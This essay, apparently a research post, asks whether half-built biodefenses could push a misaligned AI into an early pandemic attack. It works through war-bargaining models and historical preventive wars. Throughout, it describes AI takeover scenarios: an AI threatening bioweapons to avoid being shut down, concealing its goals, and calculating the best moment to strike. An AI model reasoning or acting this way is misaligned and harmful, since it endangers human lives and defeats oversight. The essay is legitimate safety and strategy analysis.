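# Preemption incentives while biodefenses are still being built

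## What is the worry about half-built biodefenses?

Biodefense means any measure that keeps people alive and society running during a biological attack or a pandemic, such as vaccines, masks, clean indoor air and systems that detect outbreaks early. Governments have built these defenses to protect against natural disease, hostile states and terrorists. Some researchers on AI risk now also consider an AI that wants control over humanity and might engineer a pandemic to get it. Good defenses would make such an attack less promising, but they take years to build, and an AI that can read the news would know they were coming. It might then decide that its best chance is to attack before they are finished.

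### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those of the people who built it or live with it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes this danger from accidents and misuse. If a terrorist gets laboratory advice from a chatbot, that is misuse, even if the chatbot has no goals of its own. A misaligned AI would itself weigh whether and when to attack.

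Takeover means that an AI or a group of AIs gains lasting control over humanity against its will. The Cold Takes blog post *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes people being "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", not just misled or manipulated. An AI could want this without hating anyone. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) derives the motive from two premises. Many kinds of power, including military power, are zero-sum, so one party's gain is another's loss. And people would probably use whatever power they had to disable or correct a misaligned AI, which gives the AI a reason to take that power away.

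The worry rests on reasoning about incentives, and no takeover has been observed. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, describes its own takeover scenario and adds in a footnote that the exact form of such an attempt is "a topic of much uncertainty".

### Why biological weapons come up

In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman imagined AIs that have already escaped their developers' control. They have no factories or army, and they run on servers that people could still destroy. Such AIs would favor weapons that require a lot of knowledge and little equipment. Nuclear weapons require uranium mines and centrifuges, but Shulman argued that biological weapons depend less on heavy equipment than any other weapon of mass destruction. *The AI Risk Spectrum*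 (2025) notes that pathogens, unlike conventional weapons, can replicate themselves and spread around the world.

A contagious weapon can spread back to whoever releases it, which has always given states a good reason to avoid such weapons. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who heads the biosecurity programme at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, called this a strong argument in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, though he added that the Soviet Union spent heavily on smallpox anyway. The argument is much weaker for an AI, because pathogens can't infect software.

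An AI may gain more from threatening to release a bioweapon than from releasing it. Wiblin pointed out that a rogue AI with weapons that could kill everyone would have very strong leverage over people who wanted to shut it down. Shulman had made the same point to Patel by asking whether a government that learned its AIs were misbehaving would still destroy the server farms once the AIs had shown that they could kill most of the country's citizens. Shulman did not think this leverage would be enough for a takeover on its own, but he thought it could hold off many countermeasures while the AIs built machinery that no longer depended on people.

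The weak point in this scenario is the AI's dependence on people. An AI cannot catch a disease, but its servers need electricity, spare parts and new chips, which people supply for now. An AI that killed its suppliers too early would harm itself. Shulman answered that the AI would first need a "seed", a compact stock of industrial equipment able to rebuild everything else, and he granted that this would require extremely advanced technology. An AI with a seed would have little to fear from mutual destruction, since it might not care about losing individual copies of itself as long as some survived.

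Snyder-Beattie passed on a less patient version, which he credited to an earlier podcast guest, Ryan Greenblatt. An AI might gamble on crippling humanity with biological weapons, then rebuilding and launching further attacks on the survivors. Wiblin described this whole line of thought as "all a bit speculative", which seems fair. Still, an AI that insists on having its own industry first has to wait whatever happens to biodefenses, while one that will accept long odds could be hurried into attacking before they are finished.

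### Four kinds of defense

Snyder-Beattie's team calls its plan the "four pillars". He presents it as a way to buy time, so that society keeps running through the early stage of a catastrophe while scientists work on a lasting medical answer. In the order he gave to 80,000 Hours, the four kinds of defense are:

1. Protective equipment: reusable respirators and similar gear keep a pathogen out of people's bodies, above all out of their lungs.
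2. Hardened buildings: homes and workplaces with clean air and surfaces give people somewhere safe to take the gear off.
3. Early detection: monitoring systems find a pathogen that is spreading before it has quietly reached a large part of the population.
4. Medical countermeasures: vaccines and drugs protect people for good or get rid of the pathogen, and so end the emergency.

Masks, walls and filters do not require defenders to know which pathogen is coming. Snyder-Beattie concedes that in biology an attack can cost far less than the defense against it, but he uses a thought experiment to argue that the attacker need not win. If one person is in a box and an attacker and a defender can each release any agent they like into it, the person probably dies. But if there are ten people in ten connected boxes and the attacker infects the first, the defender may lose that person but can wall off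 the others. He thinks the world looks more like the ten boxes, because people live spread out and it is hard to deliver anything physical to all of them.

This kind of protection gets stronger as more people have it. A respirator of the type Snyder-Beattie showed on camera filters out about 99% of particles. It has no exhaust valve, so it also filters the wearer's outgoing breath. When two people meet and only one wears a respirator, about one particle in a hundred passes from one to the other. If both wear one, about one in ten thousand does.

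Hardening is the gradual spread of biodefenses through a population. It is gradual because it takes time to fund, make and stock the respirators. Even the crash programme that Snyder-Beattie has in mind would take about two and a half years. Transitional vulnerability is the exposure that remains between the start of such a build-up and the point where it works. For example, a country that has bought respirators for only a tenth of its power-station crews could still lose its electricity.

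### Deterrence by denial, and the objection

In reply to Wiblin's point about the AI's bargaining position, Snyder-Beattie said that defenses of this sort could help with "deterrence by denial" and make biological weapons "less appealing for future AI systems". He gave the idea one sentence, as an extra argument for measures he already favored, and the conversation moved on to Russia and North Korea.

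Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail. Nuclear powers instead threaten punishment when they promise to retaliate. Denial is a well-established and current idea when applied to human attackers. An article in War on the Rocks, which covers defense policy, urged the Pentagon to adopt it for biological weapons, arguing that attackers would lose their reason to try if defenses were good enough to prevent mass damage. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard, takes its title from the idea. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), an August 2026 report from the think tank RAND treated public health preparedness as a form of deterrence.

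Deterring a misaligned AI may have to rely mostly on denial. Punishment deters those who have something to lose and expect to survive long enough to lose it. If Shulman is right that an AI may be indifferent to the loss of its copies, threatening to destroy them will not deter it much. A low chance of success should still discourage it, because any agent that wants an outcome has a reason to avoid plans that are unlikely to achieve it.

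The worry is that a visible but unfinished biodefense could provoke an early strike, meaning an attack made sooner than the attacker would otherwise choose because it expects its chances to fall. A defense deters only attackers who know about it, so a government that wants deterrence has to let its preparations show. While those preparations are incomplete, an attacker who can see them learns that an attack would be easier today than in a few years, which gives it a reason not to wait.

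This objection can be right even if finished defenses would deter an attack. It doesn't establish how strong the pressure to attack early is, and in some cases there is none. An AI that could not mount a biological attack this year cannot be hurried into one, and the same is true of an AI that has a better route to power and never meant to use a pathogen.

### Preventive and preemptive attacks

"Preemption" usually means striking first, but scholars of war use the word more narrowly. A party makes a preemptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. It makes a preventive attack when no strike is imminent, to avoid fighting later on worse terms.

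The worry about half-built biodefenses is mostly about preventive attack. For example, an AI might learn that a national respirator stockpile will be complete in three years and release a pathogen in the second year, even though no one is threatening it. This differs from preemption, in which an AI learns that engineers will switch it off on Friday and releases a pathogen on Thursday, whatever the state of biodefenses. A preventive attacker acts on a forecast, which can be wrong or can change when a budget does. It also has time to think, so defenders have more room to influence its decision than they would in the last hours before a shutdown.

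People who feel safer behind good defenses may be more willing to switch off an AI that threatens them, because its threat is much weaker. An AI that foresaw this would have a preventive reason to act before the defenses were ready, and later perhaps a preemptive one as well.

### Two closing windows

A closing window is a period in which an attacker's chance of success is falling, or the attacker expects it to fall. Hardening closes the AI's window because each shipment of respirators and each refitted building makes a biological attack a little less likely to succeed.

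People also have a limited time to stop a misaligned AI, and each month of AI progress may reduce their chance of succeeding. Shulman told Patel that AIs attempting a takeover are most vulnerable in the earliest phases, when the chips they run on are few and easy to identify, and that humanity could not recover at a late stage. *AI Emergency Preparedness* similarly says that the best time to intervene is before an "intelligence explosion", a runaway period in which AI systems that do AI research rapidly improve their successors (later models that replace them and may have different goals).

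These windows affect an AI's timing in opposite ways, so looking at only one can mislead. In an invented example, an AI puts its chance of a successful takeover at 20% today. If its capabilities stayed the same, that chance would drop to 5% once the defenses were complete, so it would have a reason to hurry. But if it expects to become capable enough over the same years to have a 40% chance even against complete defenses, its window is opening, and the biodefenses alone give it no reason to move early. Window direction, meaning whether an attacker's chance of success is rising or falling over time, depends on everything that affects that chance, including factors unrelated to biodefense. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next spring would have reason to hurry even if nobody were building biodefenses.

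In the 40% case, the other side has reason to worry. In the study of war, a power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning, and the side whose chance is falling is the one with a motive for preventive attack. That side is the AI if hardening outpaces AI progress, but if AI progress outpaces hardening, it is the people, who might want to shut the AI down while they still can.

### Where the argument has to come from

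No published work seems to be devoted to the biodefense version of this worry, though several come near it. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a forum report they say was written partly with AI assistance, otto.barten and Martin (2025) list biosecurity among the defenses against takeover and describe "blitz" attacks by AIs that are far from sure of winning. They write that an AI might attack so hastily because it expects to be shut down or replaced, has goals that fall short of takeover, or misjudges the situation, but they do not list an approaching defense as a reason. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on a RAND paper about safeguards against superintelligent AI, objects that checking and rechecking those safeguards may take years, which is too long if AI advances quickly. The commentary treats this delay as lost time and does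 not discuss whether an AI would see it as a chance to act.

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that the danger rises first because AI speeds up dangerous biology well before it is good enough to suppress pandemics reliably. The worry about half-built biodefenses involves the same pattern but a different mechanism, in which someone strikes early because they fear a coming defense.

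The gap is less surprising given how little work there is on incentives around biological weapons, even where the attackers are human. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) introduced a collection of essays on the subject by calling the discussion of how to remove states' incentives for such weapons "underdeveloped" compared with its nuclear counterpart. The argument therefore has to draw on related fields. Political scientists have worked out when a declining power should fight now, and why a bargain that both sides prefer to war can fail because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later (a commitment problem). Cold War strategists argued for decades over whether missile defenses would damage first-strike stability, the condition in which neither side sees the other as having a reason to strike first in a crisis. Writers on AI safety have asked when a misaligned AI would stop waiting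 and act, mostly without considering biodefense.

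## When does a closing window make an early attack rational?

War is costly, so two sides that could foresee roughly how a fight would end could both do better by agreeing to that outcome in advance. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, therefore argued that a state's expectation of growing weaker is not enough to explain a war. An explanation must also show why the state and its rival fail to find a deal that both prefer to fighting.

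He illustrates the point with two people who want to divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. Political scientists call this the bargaining model of war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes that war destroys a share, d, of whatever is at stake. If one side wins with probability p, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to it and (1 − p)(1 − d) to its opponent. Together they get 1 − d from fighting, so keeping the peace leaves them an extra d to divide. If the stronger side has an 80% chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the prize, fighting is worth 0.64 to the stronger side and 0.16 to the weaker one. Both then prefer any peaceful split that gives the stronger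 side between 0.64 and 0.84 to fighting.

Powell argues that even when a prize can't be divided, as control over humanity may seem to be, both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds as the war than to fight, because a lottery destroys nothing. The difficulty is getting the loser to honor the result.

Bargaining can also fail because the two sides disagree about the odds. If both people in Fearon's example were sure of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no division of $100 would satisfy both. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the model to AI and expects misjudged odds and power shifts to be especially likely there. A power shift can cause a war even when the two sides agree about the odds.

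### How a falling chance breaks the bargain

In the simplest case, two sides divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining side would win a war with probability p₁ if it fought in the first period and with a lower probability, p₂, if it fought in the second. The winner keeps everything from then on, minus the share d that the war destroys. The second period counts for δ times as much as the first, where δ is between 0 and 1. Both sides know all of this.

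If the declining side attacks now, it can expect p₁(1 − d) in the first period and δ times as much in the second.

If the declining side waits, the most the rising side can give it today is everything there is to divide, which is 1. In the second period the rising side makes the offer, and it will offer just enough to avoid a war, which is p₂(1 − d). The declining side won't believe a promise of more, because the rising side will gain by breaking it once it is stronger. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δp₂(1 − d) to the declining side.

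Comparing the two, the declining side attacks when

δ(1 − d)(p₁ − p₂) > 1 − p₁(1 − d)

An attack is rational for the declining side when the loss it expects from fighting later, in a weaker position, exceeds the largest concession the rising side can make today. The concession is what the rising side can offer beyond what the declining side would get from a war today.

If d = 0.2, δ = 1 and p₁ = 0.8, the largest concession is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If the declining side's chance of winning is about to drop to 0.2, it stands to lose 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so it attacks. If its chance will drop only to 0.5, it stands to lose 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and does better to accept the concession. With these numbers, the declining side attacks if the drop is larger than 45 percentage points.

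This can happen even if neither side is greedy, confused or suspicious. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, not because it expects an attack later. Similarly, an AI could have reason to attack early simply because people behind good biodefenses could refuse it almost anything, even if it didn't believe they would come after it.

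Fearon also notes that a rising state that foresees the danger may limit its own growth, or hand over some of the sources of its new strength, so that its rival has less reason to attack. The equivalent in biodefense would be to build more slowly or leave some defenses unbuilt, but that would mean staying exposed to natural pandemics and human attackers.

The starting chance matters as well as the size of the drop. With two periods and d = 0.2, a side whose chance of winning is below 62.5% never attacks, even if that chance is about to fall to zero, because it has too little to lose. In the earlier example, the AI's chance would drop from 20% to 5%. It would lose only 0.12 by waiting, and people could offer it up to 0.84 in compensation, so it would accept if they made the offer.

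### Why a longer future makes smaller shifts dangerous

The two-period case understates the incentive to attack. A side that has lost power gets a worse deal in every later period, but the rising side can concede no more than what there is to divide today. If the drop from 0.8 to 0.5 is followed by two weak periods instead of one, attacking is worth 1.92 and waiting is worth at most 1.80, so the side that accepted the concession with two periods now attacks. With ten periods, any drop from 0.8 of more than five percentage points is enough to make it attack. Even the AI whose chance falls from 20% to 5% would attack if it looked nine or more periods ahead.

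In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) prove a general version of this for two sides that care a great deal about the future. If the shift in power is large enough compared with the cost of war, no series of short-term deals can keep the peace, however the two sides negotiate. They mention that the rising side could pay more today by borrowing from a third party. But the lender would face the same problem as the declining side, since it could not be sure of being repaid.

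How large a shift can be without causing an attack depends on which side keeps what is saved by avoiding war. In the calculations above, the rising side makes all the later offers and keeps the whole saving, whereas in Powell's version the declining side does. This prevents the attack in the two-period case where the declining side's chance of winning drops from 0.8 to 0.2, because waiting is now worth 1.36 and attacking only 1.28. Over a very long future, the declining side in Powell's version attacks only if its chance drops by more than d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of the prize.

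A side can accept a small loss of power if it expects decent treatment afterward, but it may not accept any loss if it expects to get only what it could still win by force. A misaligned AI would probably expect the latter, since people who could safely refuse its demands would have little reason to be generous. If it also cared about the distant future as much as the present, even small shifts in power could matter to it.

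### Gradual and abrupt shifts

A slow decline gives the two sides more chances to bargain. In each period, the rising side has something new to divide and has to compensate the declining side only for the power it is about to lose.

The table shows what this takes over ten periods, again with d = 0.2, δ = 1 and a starting chance of 0.8. Attacking at once is worth 6.40 in every row. The declining side will wait only if today's concession, which can be at most 1, covers the difference between 6.40 and the value of attacking next period.

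| How the chance of winning falls | Value of attacking next period | Concession needed today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 0.5 in one step | 3.60 | 2.80 | Attack |
| To 0.5 in nine equal steps | 5.52 | 0.88 | Peace |
| To 0.2 in nine equal steps | 5.28 | 1.12 | Attack |

The total drop is the same in the first two rows, but spreading it out makes it possible to keep the peace through concessions. As the third row shows, even a decline spread over nine steps can be too fast for concessions to prevent an attack.

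Under Powell's general rule, which has the same form, bargaining breaks down when the power shift within a single period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to divide after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. Powell showed in 2004 that this mechanism links several existing explanations of coups, civil wars and preventive wars.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied a harder case, in which the concessions themselves cause the shift in power. Two states bargain over territory, and holding more of it makes a state more likely to win a later war. Fearon proved that the weaker state does not fight at once, even though giving up one province makes it harder to keep the next, as long as a small transfer of land changes the odds of winning only slightly. The state making the demands can then always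 demand a slice small enough that its opponent would rather give it up than fight.

This kind of peace can be very bad for the loser. Suppose each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, and a war would leave the threatened state worse off by a tenth of what all the land is worth over time. If the states value each period at nine-tenths of the one before, the threatened state gives up 1% of the land per period. If it starts with half, it disappears after about fifty periods without a war. If the odds of winning depend less strongly on territory, the demands stop at a stable division. Fearon's theory therefore predicts only that a state losing land gradually will not fight, and that state may still lose everything.

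The argument fails if the odds jump. Fearon's example is a mountain range or a river, where the first piece of land on the far side brings a sudden military advantage. Conceding even a little of that land gives the advantage away, so a state that would have made many small concessions may fight to avoid that one. Powell reworked the case so that war permanently destroys a share of the prize, and found that a jump guarantees war only if it is fairly large, with the threshold again at d/(1 − d).

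In Fearon's model the shift comes from the bargaining, whereas biodefenses would grow whether or not anyone bargained. The contrast between slow and sudden change still applies, as the table shows. A respirator stockpile filled by monthly deliveries lowers an attacker's chance of success gradually, while a detection network that is useless until its last part is switched on would lower it all at once.

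Powell explains preemptive attacks in the same way. If striking first improves a side's odds of winning, each time it holds back it gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden power shift. When war destroys a fifth of the prize, peace becomes impossible if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

### What moves real decision-makers

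In these models, both sides have the same accurate figures. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), focused more on what leaders believe. He proposed that the motive for preventive war depends on four expectations: how fast the state's military power will decline, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely the state is to win now with acceptable losses.

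Most of these factors have a counterpart in the calculations above. The distance a state expects to fall behind corresponds to the size of the drop, and the rate of decline to the number of steps. The prospect of winning now with acceptable losses depends on p₁ and d. Levy thinks this last factor explains why weaker states rarely start preventive wars, which fits the result that a side whose chance of winning is already poor has little to lose by waiting.

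In Fearon's account, the declining side fears a bad peace, and the likelihood of a later war plays no role. That likelihood matters a great deal for Levy, because a leader who thinks war is inevitable can only choose when to fight it. An AI that was sure people would one day try to shut it down would be in a similar position, so it would care more about when its chances were best than about any deal.

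Levy measures decline relative to a rival, so a state that is growing stronger can still have a preventive motive if its rival is growing faster. He treats war as only one response to decline. A state can also look for allies or try to rebuild its strength at home, although he expects great powers to distrust allies and rebuilding to take a long time. He also takes into account leaders' willingness to gamble and their political troubles at home, and treats the preventive motive as one of several contributing causes of war.

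### Shifts that one side cannot see

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides can see the power shift happening. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), argued that this visibility matters a great deal when the shift comes from a decision to arm. If a rival can see a weapons programme and would attack to stop it, a state has good reason not to start one, and peace holds. If the programme can stay secret, the state may be tempted to finish it and present its rival with the result. The rival knows this, so it may attack on suspicion, even when the state is not arming.

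Biodefenses are mostly visible. Debs and Monteiro's reasoning implies that a government would hold back if it saw that its build-up was about to provoke an attack. But it would do so only if it knew it had an adversary. A government that does not know an AI is misaligned has no reason to worry about provoking it, so it keeps building.

The same ignorance of what the AI wants rules out the concessions that make gradual shifts safe. If hardening lowers the chance of success for the AI that starts at 20% by five percentage points each period until it reaches 5%, then, looking ten periods ahead, attacking now is worth 1.60 to the AI and attacking next period is worth 1.08. Someone who knew what it wanted could persuade it to wait by offering concessions worth 0.52 to it today and less in each later period, so two sides that could negotiate would avoid an attack during this decline.

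People who do not know that the AI's goals conflict with theirs will offer it nothing. If its present position is worth only 0.1 per period, it gets 1.18 by attacking one period later and 1.00 by never attacking, both less than it gets by attacking now. It would wait only if it expected its chances to improve. It could ask for a better deal, but it would first have to reveal the conflict, and people might respond by shutting it down.

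## Have visible build-ups provoked early attacks in the past?

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is the closest parallel among states, because the target's build-up would end the attacker's opportunity. In July 1940 Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which increased the US Navy's tonnage by about 70% and provided for 18 aircraft carriers. A destroyer could take less than a year to build, but a battleship or carrier could take more than three, so much of the new fleet would not arrive until 1943 or later. This schedule was public. *NAVY*, an article in Time magazine, listed the deliveries due in each year up to 1944 from the ships then under construction, including six battleships in 1943.

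### Japan in 1941

*Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, one of a series of studies that former Japanese officers compiled for the US Army after the war, gives the Japanese navy's estimates. In late 1941 the navy believed it had about 7.5 usable ships for every 10 American ones. At best, it expected its strength to fall to about half that of the US fleet in 1943 and to 30% or less in 1944. It also expected to receive 4,000 new planes in 1942, when American factories would turn out 47,900.

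On 5 November 1941 Japan's army chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, told a conference before the Emperor that each day of delay would put Japan at a greater disadvantage, until the operation became impossible. He said that Japan could not keep up with American aircraft production and that the American defenses in the Philippines would "make rapid headway". He put the garrison there at about 170 planes and 42,000 troops, roughly four times the number of troops before the war in Europe. He also expected Japan's enemies to coordinate better, and he feared that by spring Japan might have to fight in the north as well.

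Japan attacked the Philippines in December 1941, while their defenses were still being built. In *Japan's Decision for War*, a chapter of US military history, Morton explains the timing partly by the American build-up. By March 1942, American naval superiority and the reinforcements in the Philippines would have made the Japanese plan extremely hazardous, if not impossible. Weather, tides and the need to finish in Malaya before the spring also favored an early date.

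American commanders saw the danger too. In late November General Leonard Gerow, of the army's war plans staff, urged a temporary agreement with Japan because even a short peace would let the army finish its preparations in the Philippines. The army and navy were willing to make minor concessions to gain that time, which is roughly what a rising side should do under the bargaining model. But President Roosevelt and his secretary of state, Cordell Hull, thought that Japan was unlikely to accept and that the offer would damage Chinese morale, so they never made it.

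American shipbuilding alone does not explain the war. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, which in practice cut off its main supply of oil. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that Japan had enough oil to keep the fleet at war for a year and a half. The loss of oil would have weakened Japan that autumn even if the United States had not been building ships.

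The order of events suggests that the oil mattered more to the decision to fight. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy*, another of the postwar Japanese studies, the navy staff had made only an "extremely rough" study of total war against the United States and Britain by March 1941, eight months after the Act. In the first half of that year, Japan did not expect an all-out war with them soon. The army and navy agreed on a strategy for attacking the Western powers in mid-August, a few weeks after the freeze. Some evidence points the other way. Admiral Yamamoto was already planning a strike on Pearl Harbor in January, and the army had begun training troops for the tropics. Morton connects that training with Germany's conquests in Europe, which had left the Asian colonies of the defeated countries exposed.

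Most likely, the embargo forced Japan to choose between fighting and giving in, and the American build-up gave it a reason to fight that winter rather than later if it chose to fight. Biodefense is much more like the build-up than the embargo. A stockpile of respirators would remove an option that an AI might want later, but it wouldn't cut off anything the AI needs to keep running.

Japan's leaders also attacked without much confidence that they would win. Navy Minister Shimada told colleagues on 1 November that the navy had a very good chance in the opening operations, but that he had little confidence in victory if the war went into a third year. When former premier Fumimaro Konoye asked why Japan could not carry on without trade and still avoid war, Premier Hideki Tojo answered that this would lead to "gradual impoverishment".

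In *Preventive War*, Levy treats Japan in 1941 as an important exception to the rule that weaker states rarely attack for preventive reasons. He cites psychological research in which people become more willing to gamble when every option looks like a loss. A long time horizon can lead even a side with poor odds to attack, and may also help explain Japan's decision.

Morton thinks Japan's main error may have been attacking the United States at all. If Japan had taken only the British and Dutch colonies, the United States might have stayed out. In a Gallup poll of February 1941, 39% of Americans supported risking war to keep Japan out of Singapore and the Dutch East Indies. The Japanese were convinced that the United States would fight if they moved south. A preventive attacker that wrongly expects its rival to fight may cause the war it hoped to fight on better terms.

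### Germany in 1914

In 1914, Russia was reforming its army and modernizing its railways, and expected to finish by 1917. Levy writes that German generals were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they could no longer win a war against Russia and France together.

Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* quotes Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, telling his Austrian counterpart in May 1914 that "to wait any longer meant a diminishing of our chances", much as Sugiyama would later argue. A few weeks later, Moltke told the German foreign secretary that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war. Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* describes the same urgency among other officers, who wanted to fight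 before war stopped being a realistic option.

This may not be why the war began. Historians have argued about its origins for more than a century, and 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* calls each consensus so far "fragile and short-lived". The best direct evidence for the preventive explanation comes from the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. He said in 1918 that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense", and that the military had influenced his policy by claiming that Germany could still fight without being defeated but would not be able to in two years. By then the war had gone badly, which gave him a reason to share the responsibility with his generals.

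*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) sets out the main positions on whether preventive thinking influenced Germany in July 1914. Marc Trachtenberg considers it irrefutable that it did, though he cites two historians who disagree. Hew Strachan holds that Moltke's views on preventive war played no role that month, and Thomas Otte argues that Bethmann was trying to keep the fighting between Austria and Serbia. Trachtenberg himself objects to singling Germany out, since French officers also thought the moment was favorable. On 30 July General Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, wrote that France would never find a better occasion.

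Dale Copeland replies that the resemblance is superficial. He argues that France and Russia mobilized because they expected war within days, while Germany wanted war because it expected to decline. If he is right, France and Russia acted preemptively and Germany acted preventively, even though all three governments talked about good and bad moments to fight.

Stephen Schuker doubts that Germany faced a threat it needed to prevent, since its leaders had no intelligence that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile and were acting on a vague danger at some unknown date. Robert Jervis finds their fears more reasonable. It may not matter here who is right, because a mistaken belief about a build-up can also provoke an attack. Russia's army programme could make 1914 look like Germany's last good year to fight even if Russia was not planning a war for 1917. An AI could similarly misread a biodefense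 programme as preparation for shutting the AI down.

Germany could also have responded by spending more on its own armed forces, which took only about 3.5% of its national income. Niall Ferguson argues that it could have afforded more but that its political institutions made it hard to raise the money. The build-up across the border looked so threatening partly because these political limits kept Germany from matching it.

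### Smaller wars and a closer look at fortifications

In 1904 Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, a naval base on the Chinese coast, before Russia could grow stronger in the region. According to Levy, the Japanese were worried about the growth of Russia's Pacific fleet, the continuing fortification of Port Arthur, and the Trans-Siberian railway, which would soon let Russia move troops east much faster. The fortifications were mainly for protection, but they also sheltered a fleet, and the railway could carry an invading army, so Japan was not reacting to a purely defensive build-up.

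Egypt's purchase of Czech weapons in 1955 had a similar effect on Israel, which attacked the following year. Israeli leaders believed a second round of war was inevitable, and they had failed to get arms from France or the United States. Levy thinks the preventive motive may have been necessary for this war, but that other causes were too. He knows of no war in which the preventive motive was enough by itself.

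### Aum Shinrikyo in 1995

The best-known hurried attack by a non-state group came after the group's leaders learned that police were about to raid its premises, and had little to do with any build-up. On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Japanese courts found that the group's founder, Shoko Asahara, ordered the attack to disrupt the police investigation. The police still raided the group two days later.

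The expected raid largely explains the date of the Tokyo attack, since Asahara and his aides settled on the plan only a couple of days before it. The raid doesn't explain their willingness to kill, because Aum had already released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing several people, when no such raid was imminent. The rush probably also made the Tokyo attack less deadly, a drawback that anyone who attacks early has to weigh.

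Aum's subway attack was preemptive in the sense used here. The group expected a police raid within days, and nobody was making the subway harder to attack. The case is a good parallel for an AI that learns it will soon be shut down, but a poor one for an AI watching a respirator stockpile grow over several years.

### Attacks on the growing capability itself

Attackers sometimes target the build-up itself. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* had already classed a proposed American war to stop an Iranian bomb as preventive, along with the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

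These attackers were trying to stop the power shift, whereas Japan in 1941 could not hope to destroy the American shipyards and hurried to fight before they finished their work. The biodefense equivalent of stopping the shift would be sabotaging a stockpile or a factory, not releasing a pathogen. Levy lists several factors in such a decision, including how likely the strike is to work, how the victim might respond and how soon it could rebuild. A delay of only a few years may not be worth the risk. Biodefenses spread over thousands of hospitals and power stations would be harder to sabotage than a single reactor.

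### Windows that nobody used

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from getting nuclear weapons, although both were hostile, weaker rivals and it could see them getting close. It had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union first tested one in 1949, and it did not attack the small Soviet arsenal in the years that followed. Officials in the Kennedy administration discussed attacking the Chinese programme, but the United States let China reach its first test in 1964.

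Germany had held back several times before 1914. 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* recounts that the elder Moltke, uncle of the 1914 chief of staff, asked for preventive war in 1875 and again in 1887, and Bismarck turned him down. Alfred von Schlieffen made the same demand in 1905, which was probably why he lost his post soon afterwards. Looking only at 1914, when generals warned that time was running out and war followed, would miss these earlier cases in which similar warnings did not lead to war.

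Britain and France also did not use force against Germany in 1936, when it sent troops into the Rhineland, which it had agreed to keep demilitarised. Many people have since argued that they should have fought then instead of three years later, after Germany had rearmed. In research that Levy describes, Scott Silverstone argues that the two governments feared that even a successful war would divide their own publics and leave Europe unstable. British leaders also expected Germany's gains in relative power to be temporary, which weakens the case for acting at once. Interest in pandemic preparedness often fades between outbreaks, and an attacker who expected a biodefense programme to lose its funding would have the same reason to wait.

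Levy mentions other restraints that are common in democracies. Voters tend to dislike starting wars, and a politician who fights now takes the political damage, while the harm from waiting falls on whoever holds office later. An AI has no voters, so although these cases show how often governments pass up the chance to attack early, they may overstate how patient a misaligned AI would be.

### What the numbers can show

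In *Windows of opportunity* (International Security, 1984), Richard Ned Lebow posed the general question of whether states jump through such windows. This is hard to answer statistically because a dataset of past wars records how strong each side was, but a preventive attacker acts on how strong it expects each side to become.

In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used the forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. Looking at pairs of states, they found that when one state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, the other became more likely to start a war against it.

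This supports the theory more directly than any single case does, because it compares the wars with the many occasions when no war broke out. But it doesn't show that attack is the normal response, since war between most pairs of states is so rare in any given year that its probability can rise a good deal and still be low.

Levy points out that statistical studies often rely on the size of armies, economies and populations. These measures capture gradual change fairly well but miss sudden gains such as the completion of the Trans-Siberian railway, and those may be the most dangerous. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) also argues, on theoretical grounds, that extreme but improbable power shifts carry the greatest risk of war.

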